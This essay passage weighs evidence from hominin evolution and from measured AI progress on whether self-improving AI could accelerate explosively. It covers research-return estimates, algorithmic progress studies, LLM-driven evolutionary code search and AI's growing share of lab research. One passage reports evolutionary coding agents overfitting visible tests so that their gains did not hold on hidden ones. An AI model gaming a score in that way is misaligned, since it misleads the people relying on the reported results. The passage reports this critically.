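Pope also compares a lifetime's learning with training, and roughly estimates how much of that learning animals lose when they die. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. If people pass on even one ten-thousandth of what they learn, and each adjustment in the brain is worth as much as one step of evolution, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes.

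These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows how much information a brain keeps or how to compare it with a genetic change. But they show how much more capable humans could become by saving a little of what each generation learned.

AI developers have no such waste to recover, because they don't train billions of networks and delete each one after slightly changing the code. Pope points out that the most effective way to use a given amount of computing power is usually to run some trials on small models, which use little of it, and then do one large training run. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's final results from models that had used between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

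Reasoning models, which appeared after Pope wrote, resemble the animals a little more than earlier models do. A reasoning model may write thousands of words of reasoning before it answers, and training then adjusts the model slightly and discards the reasoning. But developers can save the good reasoning and train the next model on it, so they can avoid evolution's problem of losing what animals learn.

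Pope concludes that if we understand why human abilities jumped, and the cause is absent from AI, we have no reason to mention evolution when forecasting AI. He compares it to a car company whose cars sometimes explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers don't do this, so they need not worry that their cars will explode too.

His explanation answers the argument from the jump, but not the argument about returns. In the same essay he says that ancestral humans' abilities rose smoothly as their brains got larger or more efficient, and that improvements to individual brains have continuous effects. This is close to Yudkowsky's premise about a gentle slope. Even if the jump tells us nothing about AI, evolution's record might still show how much harder each further improvement to brains was to achieve.

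However, the genome's small capacity makes those records difficult to use. Its roughly 3 billion letters fit into about 750 megabytes, and evolution had to encode every inherited improvement to the brain there. Developers can keep code, training data and entire trained networks, and copy them all perfectly. This should make it easier for them to accumulate improvements than it was for evolution. But it might also have the reverse effect on the slope, because a short genome favours general rules that keep working as a brain grows, whereas developers can accumulate special tricks that help today's system but not the next one.

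The two searches also select for different things. Evolution rewarded leaving offspring, while developers reward whatever makes a system useful to them or their customers. The feedback depends on a narrower trait, skill at AI research. A company could spend years making its systems better at conversation without increasing P, or it could train them directly on research and increase P much faster than their general intelligence. We can't infer how hard that skill is to improve from hominin brains or tools.

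Pope thinks AI could still take off quickly. He expects progress to speed up sharply when AI systems begin to contribute more to AI research than people do, though less abruptly than human progress did with culture. This expectation rests on AI improving AI, so it is consistent with his rejection of evolution as evidence.

### Thorstad's objections to sustained growth

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines will approach human intelligence. He disputes the "singularity hypothesis", whose supporters expect growth to keep accelerating until machines are far beyond us. For some, that means at least a hundred or a thousand times human intelligence. For Chalmers, it meant a machine as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse. Thorstad regards this as an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. As a warning, he cites a well-known 1960 model of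 accelerating population growth, which implied that the number of people would become infinite by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations expected population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad finds the existing evidence thin. Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis by pointing out that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the early days of computing, when discoveries were easy. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent but designed no computers.

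Hominin evolution is better evidence than a single comparison with Turing because it covers several stages over millions of years. But brains grew only about threefold, or half an order of magnitude. The growth that Thorstad doubts would have to continue for several orders of magnitude beyond the range the hominin record covers.

Thorstad's most important objection is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, and by the 2000s it produced less than one. Computer chips improved at a steady rate between 1971 and 2014 only because the industry made up for an eighteenfold fall in research productivity. Thorstad adds that the difficulty comes from the problem itself, so AI systems doing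 research would face it too.

He is very likely right that each further percentage gain in AI will take more research. In the model, though, this is true whenever a is greater than −1, and feedback speeds up progress whenever a is below 0. So when a is between −1 and 0, progress accelerates even though ideas get harder to find.

His own example of chips falls in that range. If capacity doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Research effort rose eighteenfold, which is a little over four doublings. Capacity doubled roughly five times for each doubling of effort, so r was about 5. This doesn't show that AI will explode, because chip capacity is not intelligence and a chip can't design its successor. But to rule out an explosion, we would need to know how fast research productivity falls for AI software, not just that it falls.

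Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If nine tenths of a process can become faster and the rest can't, the whole process can never run more than ten times as fast. For AI research, the slow part might be experiments, which need scarce computers, or training runs, which can take months. Forethought agrees that both would slow progress, but points out that better algorithms have made experiments and training cheaper in the past, so the slow parts can speed up as well. It is uncertain how far this can go. A tenfold limit would rule out the most extreme forecasts, but would still allow a decade of research in a year.

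Physical limits must end any such growth eventually. Thorstad notes that transistors are already only about ten atoms across and that new chip factories cost billions of dollars. These are good reasons to doubt rapid growth in hardware, but weaker reasons to doubt improvements in software on existing computers, where nobody knows how far away the limits are.

His remaining objection is that exponentially more computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found this pattern in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil. He adds that the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and that few people would say computers had become 33 million times as intelligent.

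But how we should interpret a straight line depends on the scale. On the chess rating scale, every 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by about ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Either scale may suit chess without suiting AI research. Thorstad is right to ask supporters what they mean by intelligence and why more of it should bring proportionally more skill at designing AI. The evolutionary argument doesn't resolve this, since brain volume has the same problem.

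A more modest claim can survive most of these objections. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* replies to recent criticism from philosophers and concedes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable. It argues that self-improving AI systems could still change enough in a short time to matter for safety. That doesn't require infinite growth or a thousandfold lead over humans, and even an r somewhat below 1 could be enough if the first doublings were quick.

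## What measured AI progress says

Like hominin evolution, AI research now provides a record of minds improving up to the human level. Unlike the fossil record, it includes rough figures for the computing power and number of people that went into each generation of models. Researchers can therefore estimate r, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research effort, without guessing at selection pressure.

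### Estimating r

Estimating r requires the growth rates of software efficiency and research effort. Efficiency usually means how little computing power a program needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If efficiency and effort both triple every year, efficiency doubles once for each doubling of effort, so r is 1. If efficiency triples while effort grows by only 73 per cent, efficiency doubles twice for each doubling of effort, so r is 2.

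Forethought collected estimates of r from the research group Epoch AI for several kinds of software and added its own rough estimate for algorithms in general.

| Kind of software | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (dividing up limited resources) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning by trial and error | 1.6 |
| Solving logic puzzles | 3.5 |
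| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Image recognition is the closest of these to modern AI, but the plausible range for its estimate runs from 0.8 to 2.4. The estimate is also based on the computation needed to train a system, whereas the feedback model concerns the computation needed to run one. The estimate in the last row is the weakest. It compares a typical algorithm's improvement of 28 per cent a year with growth of 7 per cent a year in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates.

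Forethought adjusts these figures upwards, to a best guess of 1 to 4 for r. It argues that better training combines with better prompting and faster running, which might double r, and that new abilities missed by efficiency figures might double it again. Both adjustments are judgements, and without them most of the estimates are fairly close to 1.

Some of the progress attributed to people in these estimates may be due to hardware. Computers got more powerful throughout the period, and AI researchers need computers to test their ideas. According to Epoch AI, about 90 per cent of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on experiments and other work outside the final training runs.

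Forethought replies that automated researchers could save computing power by catching errors before an experiment starts and stopping it once the result is clear. But it concedes that each increase in computing power may have made new easy discoveries available, and that these would run out with a fixed stock of computers. Forethought therefore lowers its best guess to between 0.5 and 2, a range in which progress could either slow down or accelerate explosively.

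### Whether the feedback sustains itself

The number r shows what would happen if AI did all the research. People still do much of it, so the feedback also depends on how much a better model helps them. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, multiply three quantities:

- the return to research, which corresponds to r;
- the increase in research output when AI becomes one point more capable;
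- the number of points gained when algorithms become more efficient.

If the product is above 1, progress keeps accelerating even if nobody adds researchers or computers.

The points come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) explain the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and applied it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. They assume that each model has a single level of ability and each test a single level of difficulty. When the two are equal, the model should score 50 per cent. Because different models' tests overlap, the method can compare an old model with a new one even if they never took the same test.

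Doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the index, assuming it helps as much as doubling the computing power used in training. Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.

They have almost no evidence for the remaining quantity, so they estimate it roughly from Anthropic's Claude models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's own staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded.

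At that rate, doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds 4.5 points and raises research output by 48 per cent, or 0.56 of a doubling. With a return to research of 1, the product of the three quantities is also 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the feedback would sustain itself if each point added 15 per cent to research output (nearer 17 per cent if the gains compound). So AI is probably speeding up AI research, but not by enough to sustain the acceleration on its own.

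The fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. In a separate survey, technical workers estimated their gain at 1.4 to 2 times. But 9 per cent is an average over more than a year in which AI became increasingly useful for research, so the latest points may have added more.

The result also depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. The table shows what the same method gives for the other estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list.

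| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Research gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (small models) | 0.4 | over 40% |
| 2.5 times (the largest models) | 0.8 | about 18% |
| 3 times | 1.0 | about 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | about 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | about 7% |

On the highest estimate, 9 per cent per point is already enough, although the product is still only 1.2. But research effort may now be growing much faster than the threefold rate used for these figures. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for coding by its own models had grown a hundredfold in six months. If effort is growing faster but algorithms are not improving faster, the return to research is lower than in the table.

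Two researchers at METR, a research group that tests what AI systems can do, co-wrote the paper. In a METR note (2026), they call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration. Their caution seems fair, since plausible inputs can put the product above or below 1.

### A straight line with rising effort

On Ho and colleagues' scale, the ability of the best models has risen in a roughly straight line, by 0.55 units a year, which is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. This might suggest that better AI has not become harder to find. Yudkowsky drew a similar conclusion about brains from the fossil record.

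But AI progress has required much more effort each year. The computing power used to train notable models has increased four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and the staff of the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Each unit of ability has therefore taken several times as much computing power and labour as the one before. If better brains became harder to find during hominin evolution, stronger selection may have hidden that difficulty in the same way.

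Ho and colleagues found that their units closely track the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. Adding 0.55 units multiplies that length by about 7.6. The same progress is therefore linear in their units and exponential in task length, just as the shape of brain growth depends on whether it is measured in cubic centimetres or in per cent. Neither scale directly measures skill at AI research.

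### Better algorithms on bigger computers

AI researchers can also try to separate resources from design. In 2024, Anson Ho and other researchers at Epoch AI estimated that better algorithms had made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Over roughly the same period, the computing power used for training grew about ten-million-fold. If ability depends on the product of the two, better design accounts for 38 per cent of that product's growth on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues' 2025 paper gives a somewhat higher rate of improvement in algorithms but broadly agrees with the earlier one.

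Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out where the 22,000-fold gain came from. They trained small language models, removed well-known improvements one by one, and measured how much more computing power the models then needed. Most of the improvements each saved less than half the computing power.

The improvements also helped less in combination. Their separate gains multiply to 21.7-fold, but together they gave only 7.9-fold. Biologists had seen a similar shortfall when they combined beneficial mutations in *E. coli*. Even after adding published estimates for improvements they had not tested, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of less than a hundredfold in small models.

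Most of the missing gain seems to appear only at large scale. The biggest change in language model design came in 2017, when the Transformer began to replace an older kind of network called the LSTM. In the experiments, the Transformer's advantage grew with the amount of training. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computing power to reach an easy target and about a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the computing power used in 2023 gives a 352-fold advantage.

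Developers also learned to better balance a model's size against the amount of training text, which helps large models most. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88 per cent of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

The reconstruction depends on a long extrapolation. The experimental models had fewer than 30 million adjustable connections, and the training runs of 2023 used about a million times as much computing power as the smallest runs in the fit. A small error in the estimate of how the LSTM scales would change the 352-fold figure considerably. The total of 3,360-fold is also only about a sixth of the earlier estimate, and the study leaves out later progress from reasoning models. Still, the experiments show that an algorithm's value can depend heavily on the amount of hardware used.

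This makes even the rate of progress hard to define. A series of ever larger Transformers with one later improvement seems to become 63 per cent more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM. But the same series is always twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, so by that comparison it makes no progress. Resources and design don't simply multiply in language models, so the 38 per cent credited to design above is unreliable.

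If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a company that stopped adding computers would also lose much of its algorithmic progress, which supports the lower end of Forethought's range. Cunningham and colleagues reply that developers may have found algorithms that suit large computers because they kept getting larger computers. If the hardware stayed fixed, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that use it better. Nobody has tested whether enough such algorithms exist.

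Language models provide a measured example of Yudkowsky's point that a better algorithm would bring little advantage in a spider-sized brain. Between 2017 and 2023, the computing power used in training grew several-thousand-fold, while the Transformer's estimated advantage grew from 77-fold to 352-fold. At that rate, tripling the computing power would increase the advantage by only about a fifth, so the effect may have been modest among hominins, whose brains grew about threefold. But neurons and training computation are different things, so we can't use the AI figures to estimate how much having more neurons increased the value of better wiring.

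### Evolution with a language model

Several recent systems give an evolutionary search some of an engineer's insight by using a language model to propose changes and an automatic test to select the best results.

The best-known system that uses a language model in evolutionary search is AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how it keeps a population of programs, each encoding a possible solution to a problem. A language model rewrites some of the better programs, an evaluator scores the new versions, and the high-scoring ones become starting points for the next round. The evaluator's scores serve as fitness, and the language model's rewrites replace random mutation.

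The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies this kind of search to AI agents that write code. The agents modify their own programs, and the system keeps an archive of earlier agents to build on. The share of real programming problems they solved rose from 20 to 50 per cent. The full system did better than versions without self-modification or without the archive. However, the language model inside the agents stayed the same, so the system improved only the tools and procedures around it.

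*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tests how much selection contributes by comparing ShinkaEvolve, an evolutionary system, with two simpler methods on nine mathematical problems. One method asks the language model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The other shows the model a random sample of earlier programs that ran successfully, regardless of their scores. With the same $20 budget per problem, the independent method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and the random-sample method on six.

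Both methods still used selection, since they picked the highest-scoring program at the end, and the second also discarded programs that failed to run. But neither selected for better scores from one round to the next, which lets improvements build up in evolution. The comparison also used only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so luck may explain some of the results.

Other tests are more favourable to selection. *CodeEvolve* (2025) compares a full evolutionary system with a simpler one and with a version that keeps prompting the model with the original program. Only the full system beat AlphaEvolve's result for packing 32 circles into a square. For 26 circles, the simpler evolutionary system needed more than twice as many attempts to match it. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) objects that Gideoni and colleagues' simple methods don't consistently beat both AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve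 in any of the areas they tested. It proposes another simple method that competes with the elaborate systems. Selection probably helps on some problems, but it may work in much simpler systems than the ones developers have built.

How people set up the problem often mattered more than which search method they used. On one of the nine problems, AlphaEvolve and the methods that Gideoni and colleagues tested all lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When the researchers restated the problem so that the search could consider more kinds of function, every method they tried reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large. Expert advice in the instructions also helped ShinkaEvolve, which found the best known circle packing in all three runs with the advice but in only one of three without it.

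The test most relevant to natural selection would replace the language model with random edits. A milder test varies how much the model knows. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) describes a system that searches the scientific literature before proposing a change. On a task of predicting molecular properties, its score rose from 0.791 to 0.815 with the literature search, but only to 0.797 without it. Human insight therefore enters these systems through published research, as well as through the problem statement, the instructions and the model's training text.

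The searches are also much shallower than biological evolution. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four systems, each with 100 rounds of search. The best program was typically only four to six edits away from the starting program, and most other attempts were dead ends. About 30 per cent of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. The most common edits adjusted numerical settings, but changes to a program's structure were more likely to raise its score.

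A higher score doesn't always mean a better program either. When Pelleriti and colleagues rescored programs on hidden tests, two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30 per cent of the programming problems, meaning their gains on the visible tests did not carry over. Natural selection is less prone to this problem because it acts directly on survival and reproduction, not on a substitute measure.

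### Cheap gains that run out

A public contest to train a small language model called NanoGPT faster allows a direct comparison of people and AI agents. According to The Decoder, 82 improvements have made training 33 times as fast, an average gain of about 4.4 per cent each. METR interviewed two of the main contributors and estimated that a 1 per cent gain takes about 16 hours of human work and costs around 2,500 dollars. Most of that time went on ideas that failed.

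METR then gave six AI models an already highly optimised version of the program and let each spend up to 10,000 dollars on it. Cunningham and colleagues report that the models found some improvements very cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars, while returns on human work fell much more slowly.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples and leaves the rest to people. A taller robot can reach more apples, but once it has picked everything within reach, working longer yields very little. So the speed of future progress depends on how much higher each new model can reach, which can't be predicted from the returns on running one model for longer.

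This pattern resembles the early gains and later slowdown in Lenski's bacteria, but people kept finding improvements after the agents had levelled off. The agents therefore slowed down partly because of their own limits, not just because the problem was difficult. Natural selection may have similar limits. If so, a slowdown in evolution would not show that engineers must slow down at the same point.

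### Stall, breakthrough or something in between

The 2013 report predicted that self-improving systems would either stall or break through, with little in between. AI companies now use AI for a growing share of their research, so we can begin to check this prediction.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from copying short pieces of code out of chatbots to using agents that write entire files. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures from it showing that the code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In an assessment of research decisions in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for models from 2025. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under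 human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models for these ratings.

Yet Anthropic has not reported a sustained doubling in its overall pace of progress. If 26 per cent of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, the whole would still go only 35 per cent faster. More code also doesn't necessarily mean more progress, because writing code is only part of research.

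So far, the outcome is in between. It most resembles Yudkowsky's "combustion" scenario, in which AI gradually joins a process that people already drive.

His uranium example helps explain why the middle ground between a stall and an explosion can be so wide. The reaction in a pile with k below 1 dies out only if no neutrons come from outside. With a steady outside source, it settles at 1/(1 − k) times the level the source would produce alone, which is twice that level for a k of 0.5 and ten times for a k of 0.9. AI research has outside inputs too, because companies keep hiring people and buying chips. With a feedback strength of 0.56, as in the calculation above, algorithms would improve about 2.3 times as fast as those inputs alone would allow.

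Yudkowsky could fairly reply that his prediction was about what happens once AI systems can improve themselves without people, which hasn't been tested yet. If the outside inputs stopped growing, only a feedback strength very close to 1 would keep progress steady. But even a slowdown could begin with a year of rapid progress, as in Forethought's example with an r of 0.7.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that the pace of progress is a poor guide to whether AI improvement has become self-sustaining. In its model, very productive research can bring rapid progress without self-sustaining feedback, and self-sustaining feedback can begin before anyone notices an acceleration. Growing difficulty can later end that feedback. Companies that share improvements can sustain it together even if none could alone. The presence or absence of fast progress would therefore not settle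 whether the 2013 prediction is right.

Progress in mathematics is a better test of whether difficulty rises sharply at the human level. In 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated that the hardest AI tests were still well beyond the best models, though they suspected their method exaggerated the gap. Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, was among the hardest. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. AI reached this level without first acquiring the practical skills of *Homo erectus*, and it did not stall just below the level of human experts.

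Other abilities may not improve in the same way. A computer can often check a mathematical answer, which makes it easy to train AI on huge numbers of problems. Cunningham and colleagues think progress is more likely to accelerate in work of this kind, including software and the tuning of algorithms, than in work where success is hard to measure. It is hard to measure how well someone decides which research questions are worth years of effort, and people at the AI companies still make most of those decisions.
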